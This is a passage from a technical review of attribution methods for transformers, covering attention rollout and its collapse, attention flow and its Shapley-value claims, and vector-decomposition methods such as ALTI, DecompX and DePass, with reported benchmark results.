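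Rola proved that the bound is exact when, for some pair of tokens with the most dissimilar rows, each attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Considering only the tokens for image patches, this was true for almost every image and layer in DINOv2, a family of image transformers trained without labels. Even so, the product of the layer bounds was much larger than the coefficient of the whole rollout. For the 24-layer DINOv2-L, the product averaged 0.065 over 512 images, while the averaged rollout had a coefficient of 0.0022. A small product therefore proves that a rollout has nearly collapsed, but the rollout may have nearly collapsed even if the product is large.

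The patch vectors in DINOv2-L must differ from one another, because other researchers use them to label the objects at each pixel and to estimate depth. If rollout described the whole computation, a coefficient of 0.0022 would mean that every patch ended with almost the same vector. Rola concludes that the parts missing from rollout must keep the patches distinct. These include the value vectors, the MLPs, normalisation, and learned factors that weight DINOv2's residual connections differently from ½. This fits an earlier proof by Yihe Dong and colleagues that attention alone collapses very quickly with depth, while residual connections and MLPs prevent the collapse.

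The figure for DINOv2-L exaggerates the collapse for single images, because averaging rollouts over images can only bring their rows closer together. Rola also didn't measure the distances between the vectors, but inferred from what the vectors are useful for that they remain distinct. The exact figure doesn't affect the main point, which is that a rollout can nearly collapse in a network that works well.

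### The same collapse in relevance propagation

Sixt and colleagues had already found this problem in several relevance rules for image classifiers. A rule of this kind can be written as a product of matrices, one for each layer, applied to a vector v that selects the output to explain:

relevance of the input = Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n · v

The LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions, so no matrix has a negative entry. The columns of Z_1 span a cone, the set of all their combinations with non-negative weights. Every column of Z_1·Z_2 is such a combination, so it lies inside that cone, and each further matrix narrows the cone again. Under mild conditions, the columns converge to the same direction and the product approaches rank one. The vector v can then change the size of the relevance but not its pattern.

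Rollout has the same structure, except that v selects a position instead of a class. For an image classifier, the collapse makes the explanation for one class a rescaled copy of the explanation for another. For an image of a cat and a dog, the normalised maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

To measure the collapse, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random vectors back from the final layer and calculated their cosine similarity at each layer. For most of the modified rules they tested, the similarity reached at least 0.99. Even in a network with only six layers, the median similarity for the rule with β = 0 was above 0.999999. The popular setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, even though it allows some negative relevance. Much larger values of α and β avoided the collapse but gave noisy maps.

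The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT did not collapse. The basic rule keeps the signs of all contributions. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights convert each into the other. When the researchers removed this conversion, DeepLIFT collapsed too.

Others had proposed remedies before the cause was clear. One used the basic rule in the final, fully connected layers and a rule favouring positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On the VGG-16 classifier, the choice of output could then brighten or darken whole regions but not change which details stood out within them. On ResNet-50, the maps still collapsed globally. Another remedy subtracted the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class, which made the result more specific to the class but left the convergence unchanged. The later transformer rules of Ali and colleagues keep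 the signs of contributions, so the proof for non-negative matrices doesn't apply to them.

### Causal masks and attention sinks

In models that generate text, a causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0, …) at every layer. The rows of a long product become alike, so they all approach this one, provided that the other tokens keep attending to the first token. Suppose the second token divides its attention equally between the first token and itself at every layer. Its weight on itself is then 0.75 per layer after mixing. Over twelve layers, its rollout score for itself falls to 0.75¹², or about 0.03, and its score for the first token rises to about 0.97, regardless of what the two tokens are.

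Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warned that rollout would favour early tokens in causally masked models, and suggested correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. Rola also left out causally masked models, because the Dobrushin coefficient would mostly reflect the mask.

Attention sinks make the bias worse. When no token is useful to a head, the head must still attend to something, and it often puts most of its weight on an unimportant token, such as the start-of-text marker. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that the rollouts of Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B looked much the same for different texts, with nearly all the weight on a few such tokens.

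To separate the sinks from more informative patterns, they expanded the rollout by the number of attention steps on each path. Leaving out the factor of ½ and writing A_i for the attention matrix of layer i,

(I + A_L) · … · (I + A_1) = I + Σ A_i + Σ (i < j) A_j·A_i + … + A_L · … · A_1

A model with L layers has 2ᴸ combinations of attention steps and skips, most of which use attention in about half the layers. In a rollout over 24 layers, combinations with 8 to 16 attention steps receive 94% of the weight, while those with a single step receive about one millionth. Liang and colleagues found that sinks were weakest in the single-step term and grew stronger with more steps, so the standard formula gives most of its weight to terms with stronger sinks.

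They then trained an image classifier on maps from Llama and Gemma models to recognise which text had produced each map, and tested it on maps from Qwen2-1.5B. The classifier identified the text 28% of the time from rollouts, 53% from the single-step terms and 77% from the three-step terms. The separate terms evidently preserve more information about the text than rollouts do. This test doesn't measure faithfulness, because a classifier can identify a text from a map that doesn't show which words affected the model's output.

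A large weight on a special token can also be meaningful. SEP tokens in BERT attract a lot of attention, and Pascual and colleagues showed that they can carry context from the rest of the text. Deleting special tokens from the attention matrices may therefore remove a path that information actually takes. We cannot tell from the attention weights alone whether a token carries information or merely absorbs surplus attention.

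### Rollout on semiconductor wafers

Some recent results are more favourable to rollout. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared explanations of four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They used rollout for a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM for the other three. Grad-CAM highlights regions by weighting a late layer's feature maps by the gradient of the chosen class. They measured the area under the deletion curve with deleted pixels set to zero, where lower scores are better. Rollout scored 0.211, while the three networks explained with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

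This comparison changes both the network and the explanation method, so it cannot by itself show which caused the difference. Removing pixels in random order gave scores of 0.475–0.508 on all four networks, which suggests that ViT-Tiny was not simply more sensitive to missing pixels. But Grad-CAM did no better than random removal on the two convolutional networks, so beating it there is a low standard.

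The controls on ViT-Tiny itself are more informative.

| Method on ViT-Tiny | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Rollout | 0.211 |
| Last layer's attention from the CLS token | 0.367 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

Since the network is the same in every row, the improvement from 0.367 to 0.211 is good evidence that combining layers helped. The last-layer score omits the residual correction as well as the earlier layers, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of multiplying the matrices. The Grad-CAM control is less useful. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so the gradients for the image patches are zero if Grad-CAM takes them at the output of the last layer. This would explain why an example Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny was blank.

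RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the network's confidence. It uses nothing from inside the network, but it did far better than rollout, though it required 4,000 runs per image. It also scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks, which is strong evidence that the large differences in the original comparison came mainly from the explanation methods.

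Rollout lost its advantage when Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. Its score rose to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on one of the convolutional networks became the best pairing at 0.559. They argue that zero is the natural replacement because it represents the background of a wafer map, while blurring a small defect may leave part of it visible.

On photographs of manufactured objects, with networks pretrained on other images, rollout scored worst of the four pairings even with zero replacement. Its score was 0.770 (lower is better), compared with 0.656 for RISE on the same network, although it still improved on the last layer's attention, which scored 0.857. Yet its maps overlapped the marked defects more than those of any other pairing, so a map can evidently locate a defect without identifying the pixels the network relied on.

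### Weighting attention by gradients

Plain rollout gives the same map for every class, and gradients offer a way to change this. Abnar and Zuidema suggested adjusting the attention weights with gradient-based scores. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) developed a method of this kind in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which Jia and colleagues describe as a class-specific combination of relevance propagation and attention gradients. For each attention weight, the method multiplies the weight's relevance by the gradient of the chosen class's score. It sets negative results to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix:

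layer matrix = I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

The superscript + means that only positive values remain. Multiplying these matrices through the layers gives the map.

Heads that barely affect the chosen class now receive little weight, unlike in plain rollout. The matrices also depend on the class, so different classes can produce different maps even if each product has rank one. In the rules that Sixt and colleagues analysed, by contrast, the class enters mainly through the starting vector, whose influence disappears as the product approaches rank one. This method also drops plain rollout's fixed share of one half for the identity matrix, so the product approaches rank one slowly when the gradient-weighted entries are small.

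However, gradients taken only at the actual input can miss a component whose effect has levelled off. Discarding negative values also removes opposing evidence, as does the LRP rule with β = 0.

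## Attention flow: maximum flow in place of products

Rollout multiplies weights below one, so a long path gets a tiny score even if every edge on it is fairly strong. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which limits a path only by its weakest edge. It treats the attention weights as edge capacities and computes the maximum flow between an input token and a later vector.

### From weights to capacities

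Attention flow uses the same graph and edge weights as rollout, but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that its edge can carry. A flow assigns an amount to every edge so that no edge exceeds its capacity and the amount entering each intermediate node equals the amount leaving it. An input token's score is the largest total flow possible between it and the chosen vector, such as the final CLS vector. A standard maximum-flow algorithm computes this total in a separate run for each token.

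On a single path of three edges, each with a weight of 0.5, the product is 0.125 and the maximum flow is 0.5. With ten such edges, the product falls to about 0.001 while the flow stays at 0.5.

Path scores can be added under the product rule but not under the bottleneck rule. Suppose a token feeds two nodes, both feed a third, and the third feeds the output, with a weight of 0.5 on all five edges. The two path products add up to 0.25, which is the rollout score. The smallest weights on the two paths add up to 1, but both paths use the last edge, which carries at most 0.5, so the maximum flow is 0.5.

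The two rules can also rank tokens differently. In the two-layer example from the previous section, the CLS token keeps 0.7 of its own vector at each layer and takes 0.3 from a word. Rollout ranks the word first, with 0.51 against 0.49 for the CLS token. Attention flow ranks the CLS token first, because its own path carries 0.7, while the word has two paths that share no edge and carry 0.3 each, for a flow of 0.6. The flows add up to 1.3 because each is computed separately with every edge at full capacity, so they can't be read as shares of a total.

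The maximum flow to a token is never smaller than the token's rollout score. If one unit leaves the final vector and divides at each node in proportion to the attention weights, no node receives more than one unit, so no edge carries more than its weight. This division is therefore a valid flow. The amount that reaches a token is its rollout score, so the maximum flow must be at least as large.

Like rollout, attention flow can lose the differences between positions in a deep network. If every layer has the matrix from the previous section, with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), then by the fifth layer the scores at both positions are exactly 1 for the first token and 0.9 for the second. The second token's score stops at 0.9 because the bottom layer's weights on that token total 0.2 + 0.7.

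Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the computation as proportional to d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow, so doubling the length of a text multiplies it by 4 for rollout and 16 for flow. On one short sentence, *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) reports 0.15 seconds for rollout, 2.3 for flow and 2.7 for Integrated Gradients. *FlowPrune* (2025) speeds up the calculation by removing edges and layers that barely affect the maximum flow. Its scores closely matched those of the full calculation on the LLaMA and LLaVA models, though this doesn't show that flow is faithful.

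### Agreement with ablation

Abnar and Zuidema tested flow on the same six-layer verb-number model they used for rollout. The table gives average rank correlations for the CLS vector after each layer.

| Layer | Rollout, word replacement | Flow, word replacement | Rollout, gradients | Flow, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
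| 4 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Flow's advantage on word replacement comes in the middle layers. Abnar and Zuidema attribute it to flow's looser rule. Rollout passes information on in exact proportion to the weights, while flow uses as much of each edge's capacity as it can. They argue that strict proportions don't make the scores more accurate, because the attention graph leaves out so much of the network. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

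The middle layers are also poorly suited to comparing the methods. Word replacement measures a word's effect on the final prediction, while a layer 3 score describes the CLS vector halfway through the network. The comparison is fairer at the last layer, where flow and rollout correlate equally well with word replacement and flow does better only on gradients. On DistilBERT, flow's correlation with gradients was 0.14 and rollout's was 0.13.

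Flow usually spreads its scores over a group of tokens, while rollout concentrates them on a few. Abnar and Zuidema also masked a pronoun in two sentences and compared BERT's prediction of "his" or "her" with the scores each method gave the two people mentioned. Both methods' scores matched BERT's prediction in one sentence and only flow's did in the other, but two sentences are too few to favour either method.

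### Are attention flows Shapley values?

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) tried to give flow a firmer basis. They argued that flows are Shapley values if all the players are nodes in the same layer. They also proved that raw attention weights cannot be the Shapley values of any game if some token receives more attention than another, and they extended this result to rollout.

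In the game, the payoff of a group of nodes is the flow through its members. The proof calculates one maximum flow for the whole graph and keeps it fixed, so blocking a node removes exactly that node's outflow, whichever other nodes are blocked. Each node therefore always adds the same amount to the payoff, and that amount is its Shapley value. The argument would not work for nodes in different layers, because blocking one would change the flow through another.

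The theorem therefore concerns flow through attention weights, not the model's output. Removing a token from this game closes some connections without changing the capacities of the others, whereas removing a word from the model's input can change every later attention weight, vector and logit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but they say that it reflects the model's confidence. If the flow ends at a single vector such as CLS and each position's weights sum to one, however, the total maximum flow is 1 for every text, so it can't reflect confidence.

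*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) rejects a step in the proof because nodes in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the paper's example, a node attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and a later node attends to that node with a weight of 0.5. Either token alone can supply the full 0.5, so a token adds 0.5 if the other is absent and nothing if it is present. A maximum-flow algorithm might also assign 0.5 to one token and 0 to the other, although the two are interchangeable. This would violate symmetry, the requirement that players who make equal contributions receive equal Shapley values.

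The two-layer example has the same problem. The word and the CLS token both use the middle layer's CLS node, which can pass on only 0.7.

| Calculation | Word | CLS token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Separate maximum flows | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| One maximum flow for both | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.4 | 1 |
| Shapley values, with the flow recalculated for each group | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

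The third row gives ranges because many flows reach the maximum. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's main objection to the theorem is that these flows are not unique, whereas the Shapley values of a given game are.

Metzger and colleagues avoid the competition by calculating a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value, but they call this result trivial. Any list of numbers can be made into Shapley values by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' numbers, so calling the flows Shapley values is no evidence that they are faithful.

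### Models that generate text

Metzger and colleagues also extend flow to models with a decoder, which generates text one token at a time. The flow ends at the last position because the model predicts the next token from the vector there. For translation models, which have a separate encoder for the source text, they connect the encoder's final nodes to every decoder layer and use the attention between encoder and decoder as capacities.

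A causal mask gives early tokens an advantage. Suppose every edge has capacity c and the model is about to predict token n. In a network with at least two layers, token m can send its flow through n − m positions, so its maximum flow is (n − m)·c. Metzger and colleagues require a corrected score of c for every token in this case. However, the divisor printed in their paper, 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, simplifies to 1 + O − n, which is the same for every token m, so dividing by it can't remove the advantage.

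In GPT-2 and the conversational model DialoGPT, they found that the first token had the largest flow whatever the text. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from short comments on Reddit. The uncorrected advantage and the attention sinks described earlier are other possible causes. Some changes in the scores were still sensible. When GPT-2 completed a sentence about John's profession with "doctor", the flow shifted strongly towards the word "profession".

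### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the maximum flow but change the capacities. One version uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to each attention weight, and another, called AGF, multiplies this gradient by the weight. As in the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, the scores now depend on the output being explained but omit opposing evidence, because both versions set negative values to zero before averaging over heads. The capacities as defined also omit the identity matrix that represents the residual connection.

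To get a unique answer, they calculate one flow for all the tokens together and add a penalty, called a log barrier:

penalty = −μ · Σ (over edges) [log(flow) + log(capacity − flow)]

The penalty grows without limit as an edge's flow approaches zero or the edge's capacity, so the flow on every edge stays between the two. The penalty is also strictly convex, so there is only one best solution. When μ is very small, this solution is close to a maximum flow.

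Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but they define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows in this one solution, so the result is again trivial. In the two-layer example, a very small μ gives about 0.49 to the word and 0.51 to the CLS token, whereas recalculating the flow for each group gives Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.55. The barrier therefore makes the answer unique, but it does not divide the flow that tokens compete for as the game with recalculated flows would.

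They tested the method on BERT classifiers for five datasets. They masked the highest-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted label. A larger fall means a better ranking. *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) later replaced maximum flow with PageRank, which scores each node by how often a random walk through the graph visits it. The two papers report identical results for the methods they share, so the table combines their results. It also includes Chefer, Gur and Wolf's gradient-weighted version of rollout.

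| Edge scores and rule | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, multiplied (rollout) | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Attention, maximum flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Attention, PageRank | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| Relevance × gradient, multiplied (Chefer) | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Attention × gradient, maximum flow (AGF) | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
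| Attention × gradient, PageRank | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |

With plain attention weights, flow beat rollout on four of the five datasets. Adding gradients improved flow on all five, so a large part of AGF's success comes from its edge scores. AGF also beat Chefer's method on every dataset, which suggests that maximum flow helps, although the two methods differ in both their edge scores and their rules. With the same edge scores, PageRank was slightly ahead of flow on three datasets and behind on two. The choice between them made a large difference only on IMDB.

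AGF did not score best in every comparison. A variant of relevance propagation scored 0.443 on Yelp, against AGF's 0.429. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also measured the classifiers' accuracy after masking, where lower is better. Chefer's method did better than AGF on Yelp (0.66 against 0.72) and Amazon (0.63 against 0.67), and rollout tied with AGF on AG News at 0.63.

### What a maximum flow estimates

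If the three weights of 0.5 were coefficients in a linear system, raising the input by one unit would raise the output by 0.125. The flow of 0.5 is four times too large, and the error grows with each additional edge of weight 0.5. For a single path with positive weights of at most 1, the bottleneck equals the true effect only if at most one edge has a weight below 1.

A transformer copies vectors rather than dividing a fixed quantity as a flow does. When two positions attend to the same token, neither reduces how much of that token's vector is available to the other, so nothing in the network corresponds to the competition for capacity in a maximum-flow problem.

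By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow from a token to the output equals the smallest total capacity whose removal cuts every path between them in the attention graph. It therefore measures how strongly the graph connects the two, but it doesn't predict how much the output would change, so it is neither a PIE nor an NIE.

Under the assumptions that make rollout exact, a token's attention flow is an upper bound on its true share of the final vector. This is the closest attention flow comes to measuring a causal quantity. The bound can fail in a real transformer, where value matrices and MLPs can amplify a small contribution.

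A token's attention flow can differ greatly from its measured effect on the output, as an example from Metzger and colleagues shows. Adding a smiling emoji to the sentence "John is a good killer" lowered a RoBERTa sentiment classifier's probability of a negative label from 0.89 to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely label. Yet "killer" still had the largest flow of any ordinary token, and the emoji's flow was low. When they calculated flow for single heads, the emoji had the maximum score of 1 in at least one head, so averaging the heads may have hidden its influence.

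## Decomposing layer outputs into vectors from each token

Vector decomposition includes the vectors that the attention weights multiply, which rollout and attention flow leave out. If we hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one input, an attention layer's output at any position is a sum of vectors, one from each token.

Methods based on this idea differ in when they turn the vectors into scores. Some reduce each vector to a positive number at every layer and multiply the numbers as rollout does. Others carry the vectors through all the layers and compute scores only at the end. Only the second approach lets vectors that point in opposite directions cancel along the way, because the first makes every contribution positive.

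### The sum inside one layer

Let x_j be the vector at position j, and let α_ij be the weight that position i gives to position j in one head. With W_V and W_O for the head's value and output matrices, the attention block computes

output_i = Σ (over positions j) Σ (over heads) α_ij · x_j · W_V · W_O + bias

The terms with the same j form the vector that position j contributes. The residual connection adds x_i to the vector from position i.

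Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split normalisation in a similar way in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They subtract each vector's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole sum. In the earlier example, normalisation turned (3, 1) into (1, −1). If (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the two parts become (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which add up to (1, −1). The split is exact for this input, but removing either part would change the standard deviation.

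### Lengths instead of weights

The simplest local score is the length, or norm, of each token's vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) compared this score with attention weights in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The SEP token received large weights but contributed little, because its transformed vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69). This supports the view that attention to SEP is often a way for a head to do nothing, which the weights alone could not establish. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare words, although the weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

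The 2021 paper used norms to check rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Its mixing ratio is the length of the combined vector from other tokens divided by the sum of that length and the length of the token's own vector. The ratio averaged 19% in BERT-base and 16% in RoBERTa-base, a similar model, whereas rollout's formula implies almost 50%. With the measured ratio, the rows of a rollout would become alike much more slowly.

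*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) objects that the residual vector already contains context from earlier layers, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the token's vector contains little context. That is right, but composing attributions across layers accounts for earlier mixing separately, so it still needs the ratio for each layer.

A more serious weakness of norms is that they ignore cancellation between vectors. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−2.9, 0) and (0, 1). Their norms are 3, 2.9 and 1, so the first two tokens rank highest. But those two almost cancel, and the sum, (0.1, 1), comes almost entirely from the third token. The norm of a token's vector correctly measures how far the sum would move if we removed that vector and left the others unchanged, but it is misleading as a share of the result.

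### Better local scores, still joined by rollout

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended the norms to nearly the whole layer and combined the layers with rollout. BERT normalises after each block, so a layer has one normalisation after attention and another after the MLP. GlobEnc includes both, along with the residual connections. It omits the MLP's own output, which affects the scores only through the standard deviation in the second normalisation.

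The table shows how each addition changed the rank correlation with gradient times input on three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain).

| Local score, joined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual fixed at ½ | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
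| Norms, residual fixed at ½ | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, residual and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms, residual and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Including the first normalisation without the second made the scores much worse, even though it described the layer more completely. Modarressi and colleagues found that both normalisations have extreme learned weights in a few dimensions, and that these weights tend to counteract each other. They suspect the effects partly cancel when the analysis includes both. A more exact local score can therefore produce worse results when composed across layers if it stops at the wrong point in the layer. As with rollout, agreement with gradients doesn't establish faithfulness.

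Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaced the norm with a measure of how close each vector is to the sum. Their method, ALTI, adds up the absolute differences between the entries of a token's vector T_j and those of the attention block's output y:

score_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T_j‖₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. ALTI rescales the scores to sum to one in each layer and combines the layers with rollout. It leaves out the MLP and the classifier.

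In the example, ‖y‖₁ is 1.1 and the distances are 3.9, 4.0 and 0.1, so the third token gets the entire score. This shows where the sum came from, but not that removing either of the other vectors alone would change the sum greatly.

Mohebbi and colleagues measure the effect of such a removal directly. Their method, value zeroing, sets one token's value vectors to zero in every head of a layer, keeps the attention weights, and reruns the rest of the layer. The score is the cosine distance between the original and new output vectors, which is 0 if they point in the same direction. The rerun includes the MLP and normalisation, so their effects are computed without approximation. The table gives all three scores for the example, with the sum treated as the layer's whole output and the scores rescaled to sum to one.

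| Token's vector | Norm | ALTI | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.43 | 0 | 0.34 |
| (−2.9, 0) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.26 |
| (0, 1) | 0.14 | 1 | 0.40 |

Ferrando and colleagues compared rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI by deleting up to half of the tokens, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measuring the average drop in the predicted class's probability. A larger drop is better. The results below are for BERT.

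| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all combine layers by multiplying matrices, so the large differences between them come from the local scores. Changing only the local score, from a norm to a distance, raised the result on SST-2 from 0.134 to 0.300. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, which suggests that GlobEnc needed it mainly because norms are a poor local score.

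Value zeroing did better than GlobEnc and ALTI when Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out one word at a time in sentences that test grammatical agreement. On a fine-tuned BERT, its rank correlation with the change in probability was 0.31, compared with 0.19 for ALTI and −0.09 for GlobEnc, though even 0.31 is low. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, found that value zeroing performed poorly when they masked groups of words for RoBERTa. They argue that single-word tests miss redundancy. For example, removing either "great" or "amusing" from "The movie was great and amusing" may barely affect the predicted sentiment. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different effects and the models and tasks also differed.

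### Carrying the vectors to the output

DecompX, the method in the 2023 paper by Modarressi and colleagues, stops reducing vectors to numbers between layers. At every layer, it writes the vector at position i as a sum of vectors x_i←k, one for each original input token k. The attention block and its residual connection update each one by the same formula as before:

new x_i←k = x_i←k + Σ (over positions j) Σ (over heads) α_ij · x_j←k · W_V · W_O

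Suppose two positions in the middle of the network contain only information from the word "film", and a third contains only information from "dull". The next layer takes (3, 0) and (−2.9, 0) from the first two positions and (0, 1) from the third. Carrying the vectors forward and adding them for each word gives "film" a total of (0.1, 0) and "dull" a total of (0, 1). Converting the vectors to norms before multiplying across layers instead gives "film" 86% of the score and "dull" 14%. Later layers cannot correct this mistake because the norms don't preserve the directions needed to detect the cancellation.

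DecompX passes each token's vectors forwards through the MLPs using DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a baseline of zero. It multiplies each token's part of a neuron's input z by f(z)/z, where f is the neuron's activation function.

DecompX also passes the vectors through the classifier. Each token gets a positive or negative score for each class, and a class's scores add up to its logit. If the three vectors in the original example reached a final layer that added each vector's two entries, the scores would be 3, −2.9 and 1. If the final layer used only the second entry, the scores would be 0, 0 and 1, although the vectors' norms would be the same.

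Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens, varying the percentage masked, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. They used BERT and added a question-answering task, QNLI.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the MLP | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
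| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the MLP | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX performed best on every dataset. The comparison did not include plain rollout, which had done much worse than both GlobEnc and ALTI in the 2022 tests.

The last row gives the results for DecompX without the classifier. This version converts the final vectors to norms, so its main difference from GlobEnc with the MLP is that it carries vectors between layers. Carrying vectors improved the result by 0.03 to 0.06 on three datasets and worsened it by 0.04 on SST-2. Including the classifier improved it by a further 0.07 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from measuring each vector by its effect on the chosen class instead of by its length. Measuring that effect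 still requires carrying the vectors between layers, because a method that has already reduced them to positive numbers has no vectors to pass through the classifier.

### Following one component at a time

DecompX splits each vector among all the input tokens at once. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead split every activation into a relevant part, which comes from one chosen component, and a remainder. For an attention head, the relevant part starts as the difference between the head's output and its average over a dataset. Their method, CD-T, then carries both parts forwards.

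CD-T also splits the attention scores. It computes relevant attention weights from the relevant parts of the queries and keys, then multiplies them by the relevant part of the values. Everything else, including every product of a relevant part and a remainder, goes to the remainder. So if one component supplies a value vector and another supplies the query that selects it, their joint contribution is in neither component's relevant part. Each component's relevant part and remainder add up to the true activation, but the relevant parts of different components need not.

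To find a circuit, CD-T first looks for the heads with the most relevance to the output, then for earlier heads relevant to those heads, and so on. To score one head's relevance to another, it divides the total size of the relevant part by that of the remainder, which discards the sign. Hsu and colleagues consider this useful for finding heads that oppose the correct answer, though the score does not distinguish them from heads that support it.

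CD-T's rankings matched the heads in manually identified circuits with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, across the IOI task, the date task and a task about completing the documentation of Python functions. CD-T took seconds, while a search using exact patching often took hours. It was especially good at finding the negative and backup name movers in IOI. However, later measurements cast doubt on the role of some backup heads (see the section on redundancy), so matching the manual circuit does not guarantee faithfulness.

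A more direct test kept only the highest-ranked heads and replaced the others' activations. CD-T needed fewer heads than a fast gradient approximation of patching to match the full model's performance. The manual circuits performed better than both at the same size.

### Results on newer language models

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea as DecompX to models that generate text. It carries vectors from tokens, heads or neurons through the model with the attention weights fixed, but divides each MLP neuron's output among them with a softmax. On Llama-2-13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest for factual questions and the IOI task reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by rollout, Integrated Gradients or several other methods. When the researchers kept only the highest-ranked tokens, all the methods performed similarly,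 though those based on attention did slightly better.

Carried vectors can also explain an internal quantity. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise untruthful hidden states, then gave models questions accompanied by false information. They used DePass to find and mask the input tokens that pushed the hidden states in the untruthful direction. For comparison, they masked the same number of tokens using an existing method, which selects tokens based on their own hidden states. With Llama-3.1-70B, false information reduced accuracy on one dataset from 72% to 10%. Masking with DePass raised it to 56%, compared with 33% for the existing method. DePass did better in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the exceptions were two Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

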